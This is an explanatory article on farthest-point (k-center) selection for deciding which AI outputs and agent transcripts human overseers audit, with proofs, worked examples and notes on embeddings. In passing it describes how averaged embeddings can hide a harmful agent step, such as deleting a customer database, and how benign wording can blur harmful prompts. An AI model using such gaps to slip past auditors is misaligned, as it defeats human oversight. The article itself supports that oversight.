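# Choosing which AI outputs people should label: farthest-point coverage under a fixed budget

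## The choice of which outputs people read

Farthest-point selection is a method for choosing which of an AI system's outputs people should read and judge when there are too many to read them all. A program arranges the outputs in a space where similar ones lie close together, then repeatedly picks the output farthest from everything it has already picked. Computer scientists proved the method's main guarantee in the 1980s while studying how to group points and where to place facilities, and machine-learning researchers later used the method to choose training examples. It is appealing for auditing AI systems because it limits how far any unread output can be from the nearest read one. The largest such distance is at most twice the smallest achievable with the same budget. How useful this guarantee is depends on what the distance measures and what people want the labels for.

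Suppose a chatbot has produced 100,000 responses and its overseers can read only 500 of them. The responses are the pool, and n is its size. An audit is one person reading one output and recording a judgement of it. That judgement is the label, which may be "harmful", "harmless" or a severity score. The budget, k, is the number of outputs that people can audit. Here k is 500, or half of one percent of the pool, so 99,500 responses will go unread whatever method the overseers use. Experiments in this field often label a larger share of the outputs. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports tests with about 500, 1,000 and 1,500 human labels, which covered 5, 10 and 15 percent of the outputs.

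Developers often use a second language model as a judge, and it could label the whole pool, but measuring its mistakes also takes human labels. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared the number of human labels needed to correct for a judge's error rates with the number that random checking needs for the same precision. They paired eight models with one another as test subject and judge. The judge saved human labels in only 6 of 56 pairings on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. The comparison favoured the judges, because it left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate them on. Multiple-choice accuracy is narrower than harm, so the figures may not carry over, but they suggest that developers who use a judge will still have to choose which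 outputs people check.

To choose well, a program needs a way to tell which outputs are similar before anyone has read them. It can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar outputs get similar lists. The program can then calculate the distance between any two outputs. An output that people choose to audit is called a centre because it represents the outputs near it, though it need not be in the middle of them. The covering radius, r, is the largest distance from any output in the pool to its nearest centre. If 99,999 outputs are within 0.2 of their nearest centre and the last one is 0.9 away from its own, r is 0.9.

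Two common alternatives are random audits and uncertainty sampling. In a random audit, every output in the pool has the same chance of being picked. In uncertainty sampling, people audit the outputs for which a model's prediction is least certain. For example, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson had language models pass their least confident judgements about tweets to a disaster manager.

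### What the labels are for

People can use labels to train a model, estimate how often something goes wrong, or find at least one instance of a rare harm. A selection of outputs that is good for one of these aims can be bad for another.

In training, models learn from the labels. A reward model learns to score outputs as people would, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. A harm classifier learns to flag harmful outputs. Both need to predict accurately on outputs that nobody labelled, so the labelled outputs should be varied, because the five-hundredth label on nearly the same response adds little. *AMPO* (Active Multi-Preference Optimization, 2025) applies the same principle to training the chatbot itself. A language model writes diverse responses to a query, a rater model scores them, and training uses a selection of responses that differ in both rating and meaning.

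Labels alone are not enough to estimate a rate, because they give almost no information about the outputs that nobody read. If 10 of the 500 audited responses are harmful, then by the bounds that Choi and colleagues give, the harmful share of the pool could be anywhere from 0.01% (only those 10) to 99.51% (those 10 and every unread response). Knowing how the overseers picked the 500 narrows this range. If they used random audits, the estimate is 2% with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If they read mostly the outputs that a model was unsure about, the sample will under-represent the errors that the model made with confidence.

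Even a careful design loses precision when it gives too many labels to unusual outputs. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro by the model's stated confidence and sampled at random within each group. The true accuracy was 80.54%. With 200 labels, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels and 2.46 when each got a number in proportion to its size. Equal shares give sparse groups too many labels and large groups too few. Farthest-point selection also favours sparse regions, and it lacks the random sampling within groups that kept even the equal-shares estimate nearly unbiased.

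None of this matters much when the aim is to find a rare harm. An invented example shows how a method can be good for finding harm but bad for estimating its rate. In a pool of 100,000 responses, 99,000 are near-identical cooking advice, all harmless. The other 1,000 are odd in many different ways, and 100 of them are harmful, so the true rate of harm is 0.1%. Five hundred random audits would find half a harmful response on average, with about a 39% chance of finding any at all. If farthest-point selection instead spends 450 of its 500 audits on the odd responses, and the harmful ones are no more or less remote than the other odd ones, people will read about 45 harmful responses. The search works very well, but 45 out of 500 is 9%, ninety times the true rate, so the result is useless as an estimate. The search also depends on the harmful responses being among the odd ones. If all 100 were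 among the cooking advice, the 50 audits left for that region would most likely miss them all.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) already separated two of these aims from the usual goal of an accurate model. In active search, the score is the number of members of some class that the searcher finds. In active surveying, the aim is to estimate the size of the class, and the score improves as the remaining variance in that estimate shrinks. The paper warns that a set of labels can do very well on either task and still leave a model that is uncertain or wrong over large parts of the data.

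Their goal, though, is to find as many members as possible, which is more demanding than finding at least one. In one of their examples, two outputs are certain to share a label and a third is unrelated to them. The paper uses symbols, but suppose the pair is harmful with probability 0.3, the third output is harmful with probability 0.4, and there is time for two audits. Reading the third output first, since it is the most likely to be harmful, yields 0.7 harmful outputs on average. Reading one of the pair first yields 0.88, because if it is harmful, the reader knows the other is too and can read it next. The chance of finding at least one harmful output is 58% in either order. Farthest-point selection ignores labels and moves away from whatever it has already picked, so it is better suited to finding first examples of harms than to collecting every case of a harm that people have already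 seen.

### The k-center problem

The goal behind farthest-point selection has an exact statement, the k-center problem: choose k points so that the largest distance from any point to its nearest chosen point is as small as possible. As a formula:

$$\min_{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = k}\ \ \max_{x \in X}\ \ \min_{s \in S}\ d(x, s)$$

X is the pool and x is any output in it. S is the set of outputs that people will audit, |S| is its size, and s is any output in it. The distance between x and s is d(x, s). The formula is easiest to read from the right. The innermost minimum is the distance from x to the nearest output in S. The maximum is the largest such distance for any x in the pool, which is called the covering radius of S. The minimum on the left selects the set of k outputs with the smallest covering radius. For 500 outputs out of 100,000 there are about 10<sup>1365</sup> possible sets, too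 many for anyone to try them all.

The distance d should be a metric. Among other things, this means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B (the triangle inequality). The guarantee of farthest-point selection depends on this inequality.

Because the formula takes a maximum, its value depends only on the output farthest from its nearest centre. If the other 99,999 outputs all moved closer to their centres, the value would not change. Common clustering methods add up the distances instead. K-medoids picks k actual data points to minimise the sum of the distances from all points to their nearest pick. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster averages, and an average is usually not an output that anyone could read.

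Suppose 100 outputs lie on a line, with 50 at position 0, 49 at position 4 and one at position 20, and the budget is two. K-medoids chooses one output at 0 and one at 4. The distances then add up to 16, all from the output at 20, which nobody reads. Choosing centres at 0 and 20 instead raises the sum to 196 but reduces the covering radius from 16 to 4, so this pair is optimal for the k-center problem (as is 4 and 20). People then read the output at 20 but none of the 49 at position 4, which are almost half the pool. This is a poor choice for estimating a rate, but it may be the right one for finding a rare harm, if the output at 20 is dangerous and not a garbled string of characters.

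Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, saw the same tendency in practice. They attributed the poor results of a k-medoids method in their experiments to its choosing cluster centres, which their initial random sample had probably already covered, instead of points in the tails of the data.

Their version of the formula also allows for existing labels. Points that are already labelled count as centres from the start, and the budget applies only to additional ones. An audit team with last month's labels in the same embedding space can do the same and use none of its budget on regions those labels cover, provided the old labels still hold.

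### From police stations to training labels

The problem was first posed for roads and telephone exchanges in 1964, when Hakimi, in *Optimum Locations of Switching Centers and the Absolute Centers and Medians*, asked where to build a police station in a highway system and where to put a switching centre in a communication network. He showed that the best place for the switching centre is always at one of the network's nodes, while the best place for the police station may be partway along a road. Auditors, by contrast, can only choose centres from existing outputs. A year later, in *Optimum Distribution of Switching Centers in a Communication Network*, Hakimi asked for the smallest number of policemen such that nobody on the highways is farther than a given distance from one. Overseers who have not yet fixed a budget face the same question, since they need to know how many outputs they must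 read for every output to lie within a chosen distance of one they have read.

Megiddo and Supowit (1984), in *On the Complexity of Some Common Geometric Location Problems*, proved that minimising the largest distance and minimising the sum of distances are both NP-hard for points in the plane. This means no fast method can solve every case exactly unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. For the largest distance, they showed that even getting sufficiently close to the optimum is NP-hard.

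Three papers from 1985 settled how close a fast method can come to the optimum. In *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*, Gonzalez gave the farthest-point procedure and proved that its result is at most twice the optimum. He measured the largest distance between two points in the same cluster rather than the covering radius, but the factor of two holds for both. In *A Best Possible Heuristic for the k-Center Problem*, Hochbaum and Shmoys reached the same factor by a different method and showed that no fast method can guarantee a smaller one unless P equals NP. In *A simple heuristic for the p-centre problem*, Dyer and Frieze let points have different weights and bounded the ratio to the optimum by 3 or 1 + α, whichever is smaller, where α is the largest weight divided by the smallest. With equal weights, α is 1 and the bound is again two. Weights could matter for audits,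 because overseers may care more about leaving some outputs far from any centre than others.

Sener and Savarese applied farthest-point coverage to choosing labels much later, in a paper posted in 2017 and published in 2018. They wanted to train image classifiers with as few human labels as possible. Because these classifiers take long to train, retraining after each label was impractical, so they needed to choose thousands of images at once. They found that uncertainty-based methods tended to pick similar images and left large parts of the data untouched. They therefore treated the choice as a k-center problem and gave a theorem relating the covering radius to the classifier's error. Both the theorem and the experiments concern the first of the three aims, an accurate model. Someone looking for harmful outputs can use the same objective and algorithm, but needs a separate argument that a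 small covering radius helps to find harm.

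## Turning outputs into points: what to compare and how to measure distance

Farthest-point selection uses only the distances between outputs. Its picks therefore depend on decisions that overseers make before it runs: what counts as one output, which model computes the embeddings, and how to calculate the distance between two embeddings. A poor decision can place a dangerous output very close to a harmless one, and the selection method cannot then distinguish them.

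### What counts as one output

The same chatbot response can be harmless or dangerous depending on the prompt. "Yes, you can take them together" is fine as a reply about vitamin C and zinc, but dangerous as a reply about two drugs that interact. If a program embeds only the responses, these two replies become the same point, and reading one seems to cover the other. Embedding each prompt together with its response separates them, but a long prompt can dominate the embedding, so that two very different answers to the same long question end up close together.

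Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models*, embedded only the prompts because they were choosing which prompts people would write responses to, and those responses didn't exist yet. In an audit, the responses already exist and may be harmful. Embedding only the prompts would put every response to the same prompt at a single point.

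Choosing what to compare is harder for agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. The transcript, or record, of one task may contain hundreds of messages, tool calls and results. Overseers can treat either the whole transcript or each step as one output.

A single embedding for a long transcript can hide a harmful step, because many embedding models compute a vector for each word or word piece (token) and then average them. Suppose two transcripts have 100 steps of equal length and differ only at step 60, where one agent saves a file and the other deletes a customer database. If the vectors for those two steps are 1.4 apart, the averages are only 1.4/100 = 0.014 apart. Harmless transcripts usually differ from one another by more than that, so the one with the deletion will not stand out. Real models are more complicated because each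 token's vector also depends on the text around it, but averaging still dilutes the difference. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) proves more generally that the more neighbours each vector in a set is averaged with, the closer all the vectors move to the mean of the whole set.

Detectors have the same problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small classifiers on Gemini's internal states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One design uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so that a long context does not hide a short harmful passage, and it did better than averaging on long prompts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares the two approaches for detecting false statements in long answers, using AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad answer above a random good one.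 On the model Mistral-Nemo, taking the maximum beat averaging by 8.1 percentage points when answers could run to 256 tokens and by 12.1 when they could run to 1,024. On a smaller model, the gap was only about one point at either length.

These detectors learn from labels which tokens deserve a high score. Farthest-point selection has no such score, but it can use steps as its points. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system for analysing agents that does this, with one embedding for each message, tool call and result. Splitting transcripts into steps also helps because embedding models cut off input beyond a maximum length, so a harmful step late in a long transcript may not affect the whole transcript's embedding at all.

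Splitting 100,000 transcripts of 100 steps each into single steps makes a pool of ten million points, and a person can rarely judge a step without reading what came before it. *JANUS* (2026) uses a unit in between, the transcript up to a decision point. Its labels are safe, unsafe and potentially unsafe, and GPT-5.5 labeled 22,415 of 75,180 partial transcripts (30%) potentially unsafe. People who audit partial transcripts may need a middle label too.

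The label also has to match the unit being compared. *StepSafe* (2026) reports that public benchmarks for agent safety have one label per transcript, so its developers had a language model label the steps. Human auditors can record both kinds of label at once. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) asks annotators to judge the whole transcript and, if it is unsafe, to mark the step where the risk began. *HINTBench* (2026) also labels each transcript and lists its risky steps, with the type of risk for each.

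Overseers who want to select whole transcripts can still compare them step by step. A program measures the distance from each step in either transcript to the nearest step in the other, then takes the largest of these distances. This is called the Hausdorff distance, and it obeys the triangle inequality if the distance between steps does. In the database example it would be 1.4 instead of 0.014, if no other step in the harmless transcript is closer to the deletion. But one garbled tool result would make a harmless transcript seem just as far from the others.

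### What the embedding treats as similar

One embedding model may place two outputs close together while another places them far apart. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that the kind of similarity a model captures depends on what its developers trained it to do, so no model is best for every purpose. Researchers who choose outputs for labelling have used quite different representations.

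Sener and Savarese compared images using the activations of an image classifier's final fully connected layer, one of the last stages before its answer. Two images are close if the classifier processes them in nearly the same way, so differences that do not matter to its task tend to shrink. They retrained the classifier after each round of labels, which also changed the distances. Their method had its largest lead when the classifier also learned from unlabelled images, which they attributed to better features. An audit could similarly use the internal activations of a harm classifier. This could bring similar harms together, but training the classifier requires labels, and a kind of harm it has never learned to recognise may be placed among the harmless outputs.

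Bhatt and colleagues represented each text by the last hidden state of LLaMA-2, the vector from which the model predicts the next token. This needs no human labels, but two texts may be close because they are likely to continue in similar ways, which can depend on topic, style, format or the task in the prompt. It is hard to know in advance which of these will affect the distance most.

*Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (Su, Kasai and colleagues, 2022) used Sentence-BERT, a model that produces embeddings for comparing the meaning of sentences. Such embeddings reflect what a text is about much more than how it is written. They are a reasonable starting point for auditing ordinary prose, where overseers want to cover many subjects and do not care about differences in tone.

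How texts are turned into vectors matters a great deal for farthest-point selection. In *Ordered Semantically Diverse Sampling for Textual Data*, Tiwari, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the method on 22 datasets of texts with known categories. They counted a pick as wasted if it came from a category already seen while an unseen one was still available. Judging from their figures, farthest-point selection wasted about 3% more picks than random choice with an OpenAI embedding model, and about 52% more with TF-IDF vectors, which reflect only the words in a text and how often they occur. Their datasets contained few outliers, though, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method finds rare harms.

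An audit for harm would ideally use an embedding that separates harmful from harmless text on the same topic. The hidden states of language models contain information about harm. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.98 for a small network trained to tell harmful from benign prompts using the final-layer states of Llama 3.1-8B. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that different categories of harm correspond to different directions in a model's internal space. Sentence embeddings also contain some of this information. The classifier in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) uses them to separate harmful from benign prompts, although innocent-sounding wording moves harmful prompts into the region between the two groups.

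A classifier can separate outputs that plain distance places close together, because it learns which directions matter and ignores the rest, while distance counts them all. Suppose a harmful and a harmless answer about chemistry are 0.1 apart, entirely along one direction, while harmless answers about different subjects are typically 1.0 apart. A classifier that has learned that direction can reliably tell the two chemistry answers apart. Farthest-point selection treats them as almost the same output and uses its audits on outputs that differ in subject.

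The classifiers may also have succeeded by detecting wording more than harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers trained on models' internal states were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) finds that benign prompts about subjects such as drugs and crime resemble harmful prompts much more than routine requests do, although it compares prompts by trends in a model's internal uncertainty (entropy) rather than by distance between sentence embeddings. Kramár and colleagues similarly note that harmful cybersecurity requests look very much like common and valuable defensive ones. Until overseers have tested their own embedding on labelled outputs, they should assume that it separates subjects better than it separates harmful from harmless text on the same subject.

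One response is to embed more than the text. *ProbeLLM* (2026) embeds each failed prompt together with information about the error, so distance reflects how the model failed as well as the topic. *FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks largely by which models fail at them, and finds this more informative than the tasks' content. Both methods start from known failures, which an audit does not yet have. But overseers can add any signal that exists for the whole pool, such as a harm score from an automatic judge. A weighted sum of metrics is still a metric if the weights are positive, as *Dynamic User-Defined Similarity Searching in Semi-Structured Text Retrieval* (2007) notes. If the judge scores the two chemistry answers 0.9 and 0.2, adding the difference raises their distance from 0.1 to 0.8, though this helps only with harms the judge can detect.

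### Why cosine distance needs a repair

Most software compares embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual way to turn the similarity into a distance is to subtract it from 1. The result, cosine distance, is not a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality.

Under cosine distance, going from one vector to another can be shorter through a third vector than directly. Suppose the vectors are at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.707, so each 45-degree step has a cosine distance of about 0.293. The two steps add up to about 0.59, while the direct distance from 0 to 90 degrees is 1.

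This is enough to break farthest-point selection's guarantee that the covering radius is at most twice the optimum. Suppose these three vectors are the whole pool, the budget is one, and the method starts with the vector at 0 degrees. The covering radius is then 1. The best choice, the vector at 45 degrees, gives a radius of 0.293, so the method's radius is 3.4 times the optimum.

The repair is to scale every vector to length 1 and use ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. For vectors x and y of length 1 at an angle θ:

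$$\|x-y\|^2 = x\cdot x + y\cdot y - 2\,x\cdot y = 2 - 2\cos\theta, \qquad d(x,y) = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

| Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | Euclidean distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.707 (45 degrees) | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 (60 degrees) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 (90 degrees) | 1 | 1.41 |

In the three-vector example, the two short steps now add up to 1.53, more than the direct distance of 1.41. Starting at 0 degrees gives a radius of 1.41, which is 1.85 times the optimum of 0.77 and within the guarantee.

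Farthest-point selection picks the same outputs with the repaired distance as with cosine distance, if it starts from the same output and breaks ties in the same way. It only compares distances, and both distances put all pairs in the same order because cosine distance is half the square of the repaired distance. The repair changes only the radius and what overseers can conclude from it. A factor of two in the repaired distance becomes a factor of four in cosine distance. A team that has already used cosine distance can keep its selection and recalculate the radius.

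The angle itself is another option. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (2012) shows that it is also a metric. Some teams, including Bhatt and colleagues, have measured Euclidean distance between the hidden states without scaling them. That is a metric too, but it treats two vectors that point in the same direction as different if one is longer.

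Many search programs also use the triangle inequality to save time by ruling out distant points without comparing them. *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) warns that their results may be incomplete if the distance does not obey the inequality. A program that searches for each output's nearest centre in this way could miss it and report the wrong radius.

### Near-duplicates

Language models produce many outputs that are almost the same. *Less is More* (Tavakkol, Springer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces hundreds of slightly varied positive comments when writing training data about people's opinions of a new product. Farthest-point selection needs no special step to handle such near-duplicates. Once it has picked one, the others are at or near distance 0 from it, so they won't be picked while any output farther from those already selected remains.

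Overseers may still want to remove near-duplicates first to save computing time. If they keep one output from each group, and every removed output is within 0.2 of a kept one, then by the triangle inequality a selection that covers the remaining outputs within 0.5 covers the original pool within 0.7. Each removed output must be close to a kept one, not just to other removed outputs, because the ends of a chain of five outputs, each 0.2 from the next, can be almost 0.8 apart. Overseers should also record how many near-duplicates each kept output represents, because they will need the counts to estimate a rate.

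A more serious risk is that two outputs with opposite meanings can have nearly identical embeddings. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98. Under the repaired distance, the agreeing pair is 0.28 apart and the contradictory pair is 0.20 apart, so any threshold that merges the harmless rewording also merges the contradiction.

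*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small edits that change a sentence's meaning, such as swapping its subject and object or attaching an adjective to a different noun. A medical chatbot might tell one patient to take a drug with food and never with alcohol, and use the same words to tell another to take it with alcohol and never with food. It is safest to remove only exact copies automatically, and to compare the wording of other close pairs before dropping either one.

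Tavakkol and colleagues set a much looser limit for choosing training data. They let one text represent another if the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.707, which is a distance of up to 0.77. That may be close enough to teach a classifier about a general subject, but it is far too loose for deciding that nobody needs to read an output.

### Asking whether an output is new

Everything so far assumes that one fixed distance suits the task. Tiwari and colleagues instead suppose there is an oracle, a source of correct answers, that takes a list of outputs and reports whether the last one is new compared with the earlier ones. What counts as new depends on the task. Given the strings 1A, 1B and 2B, an oracle that compares first characters would classify 1B as a repeat and 2B as new. One that compares second characters would do the reverse. In a harm audit, "new" could mean a kind of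 harm that nobody has recorded yet, whatever the output's subject.

In their experiments, though, the oracle only scores the finished selection. It consists of the texts' known categories, which the selection method doesn't use. That method still relies on embeddings. It finds the directions along which the pool varies most and picks the texts at both ends of each, plus some near the middle of all of them. With the OpenAI embeddings, random choice wasted 13.3% more picks than this method, and farthest-point selection wasted 16.5% more. But the method doesn't guarantee a limit on how far an unread output can be from the nearest one that people read.

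An audit team could instead consult an oracle while choosing. A person could be the oracle, but reading the outputs uses up the budget. A cheap model could answer for the whole pool. Dar's system includes "decision models", which answer a fixed question, such as a yes-or-no question, with a probability and no written explanation. They can sort steps by a definition when distance works badly, for example when long blocks of irrelevant code dominate the embeddings. Dar calls this part experimental and has not yet tested it end to end.

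Yes-or-no judgments of whether two outputs are the same kind also lose information about how different they are. A team could set the distance to 0 for outputs of the same kind and 1 for outputs of different kinds. This distance obeys the triangle inequality only if, whenever A matches B and B matches C, A also matches C. Tiwari and colleagues give an example where that fails, using the numbers 1 to 7 and counting two numbers as the same if they differ by less than 3. 1 matches 3 and 3 matches 5, but 1 does not match 5. The order of picks then matters. Picking 1, 4 and 7 gives three numbers that all count as different, but after picking 1 and 5, no remaining number counts as different from both.

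Farthest-point selection can select more outputs than people have time to read, and a model can then remove those that seem to repeat a kind already on the list. Removing a candidate can increase the covering radius, so the team should recalculate the radius using only the outputs that people read.

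## Running farthest-point selection and proving its guarantee

Once every output has an embedding and the distance between embeddings obeys the triangle inequality, farthest-point selection takes a few lines of code. The method never uses the new labels, so a program can choose all the outputs to label before anyone reads one.

### The steps

1. Choose the starting centres. If people have already labelled some outputs in the pool, use all of those. Otherwise use any one output.
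2. For every output, calculate the distance to its nearest centre and store it.
3. Make the output with the largest stored distance a new centre. If several outputs tie, take any of them.
4. Calculate the distance from every output to the new centre. Where this is smaller than the stored distance, replace the stored distance with it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out. The largest stored distance is then the covering radius.

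Because the program stores the distances, it only has to compare each output with the newest centre at each step. Choosing k centres takes about n × k distance calculations. For 500 centres and 100,000 outputs that is 50 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a minute if each embedding has 1,000 numbers. General-purpose methods cannot do much better. Forster and Grösbacher (2026), in *An experimental evaluation of static k-center clustering algorithms on graphs*, cite a proof that the number of distances a method must look up grows at least in proportion to n × k. Faster methods exist when the distances are shortest paths through a network, but to use them on embeddings, someone would first have to build a network from the embeddings.

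The budget affects only when the program stops. If two runs start from the same output and break ties the same way, the first 300 picks of a run with a budget of 500 are the same as the picks of a run with a budget of 300. A team can therefore read the outputs in the order they were picked, stop when it runs out of time, and continue from the same place later.

Just before a new pick becomes a centre, its stored distance equals the covering radius of all the earlier centres. *Fair Range k-center* (2022) states as a lemma that these distances never increase from pick to pick, since a new centre can only reduce stored distances. By recording these distances, the program gets the covering radius for every budget up to k from a single run.

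### An example with seven outputs

Suppose seven outputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, the budget is three, and the program starts at 0. The table shows the stored distances after each pick.

| Output at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After picking 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
| After picking 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 0 |
| After picking 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

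The output at 30 is farthest from 0, so it is selected second. The output at 12 is then 12 away from its nearest centre, more than any other, so it is selected third. The covering radius is now 2, because the outputs at 2 and 10 are each 2 away from their nearest centre.

The best choice is 1, 11 and 30, which has a radius of 1. No three centres can do better, because the other four outputs are each at least 1 away from any centre. Farthest-point selection gives a radius of 2 from all seven starting points, exactly twice the smallest possible radius. The method tends to pick outputs at the ends of groups, while the best centres here are in the middle.

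### Why the radius is at most twice the best

This version of the proof comes from Wilson's *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on δ-Covers* (2026). Let r be the covering radius after k picks, and let x be an output at distance r from its nearest centre.

The k centres and x are k + 1 outputs, and every two of them are at least r apart. Each centre is at least r from x because the nearest one is r away. For two centres, call the earlier pick a and the later one b. When the program picked b, the stored distance of x was at least r, because stored distances never rise and this one ended at r. The program picked b because no output had a larger stored distance, so b was also at least r from every centre already chosen, including a.

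Now take any other set of k centres, including the best one, and call its covering radius R. Each of the k + 1 outputs is within R of one of these centres. There are more outputs than centres, so at least two of the outputs, u and v, are within R of the same centre c. By the triangle inequality:

$$r \;\le\; d(u,v) \;\le\; d(u,c) + d(c,v) \;\le\; 2R$$

So R is at least r/2 for any choice of k centres. In the example, the outputs at 0, 2, 12 and 30 are all at least 2 apart. With three centres, two of these outputs must share a nearest centre, so the radius is at least 1.

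The other centres don't have to be outputs in the pool. *Coresets for Continuous k-Center in Hyperbolic Space* (2026) applies the same argument to centres anywhere in the space. Even if overseers could write 500 ideal outputs to represent the pool, instead of choosing 500 existing ones, they could not get the radius below r/2.

### Starting from old labels, and reading a set number from each group

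Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern (2019), in *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization*, prove that the factor of two also holds when the run starts from existing labels and is compared with the best k additions to them. The k new centres and x are at least r from one another and from every old centre. The proof needs one extra case, in which a rival set of k additions leaves one of these k + 1 outputs with an old centre as its nearest. The rival set's radius is then at least r. Otherwise, two of the outputs have the same addition as their nearest centre, and the rival set's radius is at least r/2 as before.

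If a team has 200 old labels and adds 500, the radius is at most twice what the best 500 additions would give. It could be more than twice what the best 700 outputs chosen from scratch would give, for example if the old labels are all in one corner of the space and cover little of the rest.

Kleindessner and colleagues mainly studied a harder problem, in which each of several groups must supply a set number of centres. An audit team would face this problem if it had to read 250 outputs in English and 250 in Spanish. The paper's method first runs farthest-point selection without the quotas. If it picks too many English outputs, it replaces some of them with Spanish outputs whose nearest centre is the one being replaced. If there are still too many, it runs farthest-point selection again on the outputs around the remaining English centres.

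The quotas weaken the guarantee from a factor of two to a factor of 3 · 2<sup>m−1</sup> − 1 for m groups, which is five for two groups and eleven for three. Kleindessner and colleagues never observed a large factor in their simulations, even with many groups, so the actual factor is probably smaller than this in most audits. A team can check its own case by also running the method without quotas. Half the radius from that run is a lower limit on the radius of any selection of the same size, with or without quotas.

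### What half the radius tells an auditor

Finding the smallest possible radius is hard, but r/2 is a lower limit on it that requires no extra computation. If 500 farthest-point picks give a radius of 0.6, no other 500 outputs can give a radius below 0.3. Overseers who need a radius of 0.2 therefore need more audits, because no selection of 500 outputs can reach it.

The next table extends the seven-output example to five picks and compares this limit with the true optimum. The outputs at 2 and 10 tie for the fourth pick, and the table lists 2 first.

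| Number of picks | Latest pick | Covering radius r | Lower limit r/2 | Smallest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| 2 | 30 | 12 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

After five picks, the selection is optimal, although we couldn't tell this from the limit alone. The selection's covering radius can also be nearly twice the smallest possible radius for several budgets in a row.

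Running the method from several starting points can narrow the gap. Suppose three runs give radii of 0.64, 0.60 and 0.56. The team should use the selection with radius 0.56. But the run with radius 0.64 proves that no selection of this size has a radius below 0.32, so the chosen selection's radius is at most 0.56/0.32 = 1.75 times the optimum.

A team can also set a target radius instead of a budget. Ceccarello, Pietracaprina and Pucci (2018), in *Solving k-center Clustering (with Outliers) in MapReduce and Streaming*, point out that the program can keep adding centres until it reaches the target. The proof then gives lower and upper limits on how many audits the target requires. Suppose the target is 0.2, and the radius first falls to 0.4 or less after 1,200 picks and to 0.2 or less after 9,000. Then 9,000 audits are enough, and at least 1,200 are needed, because the first 1,200 picks are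 all more than 0.4 apart and no centre can be within 0.2 of two of them. The team knows both limits before it audits anything.

### Why no fast method can guarantee less than two

Dyer and Frieze found the farthest-point method independently of Gonzalez. Some later writers wrongly credit it to Hochbaum and Shmoys, whose method works differently. Forster and Grösbacher note that Plesník independently discovered the Hochbaum-Shmoys method.

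Unlike farthest-point selection, the Hochbaum–Shmoys method starts by guessing a radius. It goes through the outputs in any order and makes each one a centre if it is farther than the guess from every centre so far. If this produces more than k centres, the guess is too small. The program searches the distances in the pool for a guess that produces at most k centres when the next smaller distance produces more. This gives the same factor of two for the same reason, since the program found more than k outputs that are all farther apart than the smaller guess.

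Hochbaum and Shmoys proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor below two unless P equals NP. Ceccarello and colleagues credit this result to Gonzalez, while McClintock and Wirth (2016), in *Efficient Parallel Algorithms for k-Center Clustering*, credit Hsu and Nemhauser.

The proof uses the dominating set problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a group contains k people such that everyone else in it is a friend of at least one of them. To turn this into a k-center problem, set the distance between two people to 1 if they are friends and 2 if they are not. These distances obey the triangle inequality, because any two steps add up to at least 2, the largest distance. The smallest possible radius is 1 if k such people exist and 2 otherwise. A method that guaranteed a factor of 1.9 would find a radius of at most 1.9 whenever the optimum is 1, and that radius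 would have to be 1 because the only distances are 0, 1 and 2. The method would therefore solve every dominating set problem.

This limits what a fast method can guarantee for every possible pool, but it is a poor guide to how well one does on a typical pool. On 40 standard test problems from operations research, the radius from farthest-point selection averaged about 1.5 times the optimum. A much slower method called CDS averaged 1.02 times the optimum, although its guarantee is only a factor of three. Those problems concern where to put facilities in a network, so the averages may be different for text embeddings.

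### Searching for the exact optimum

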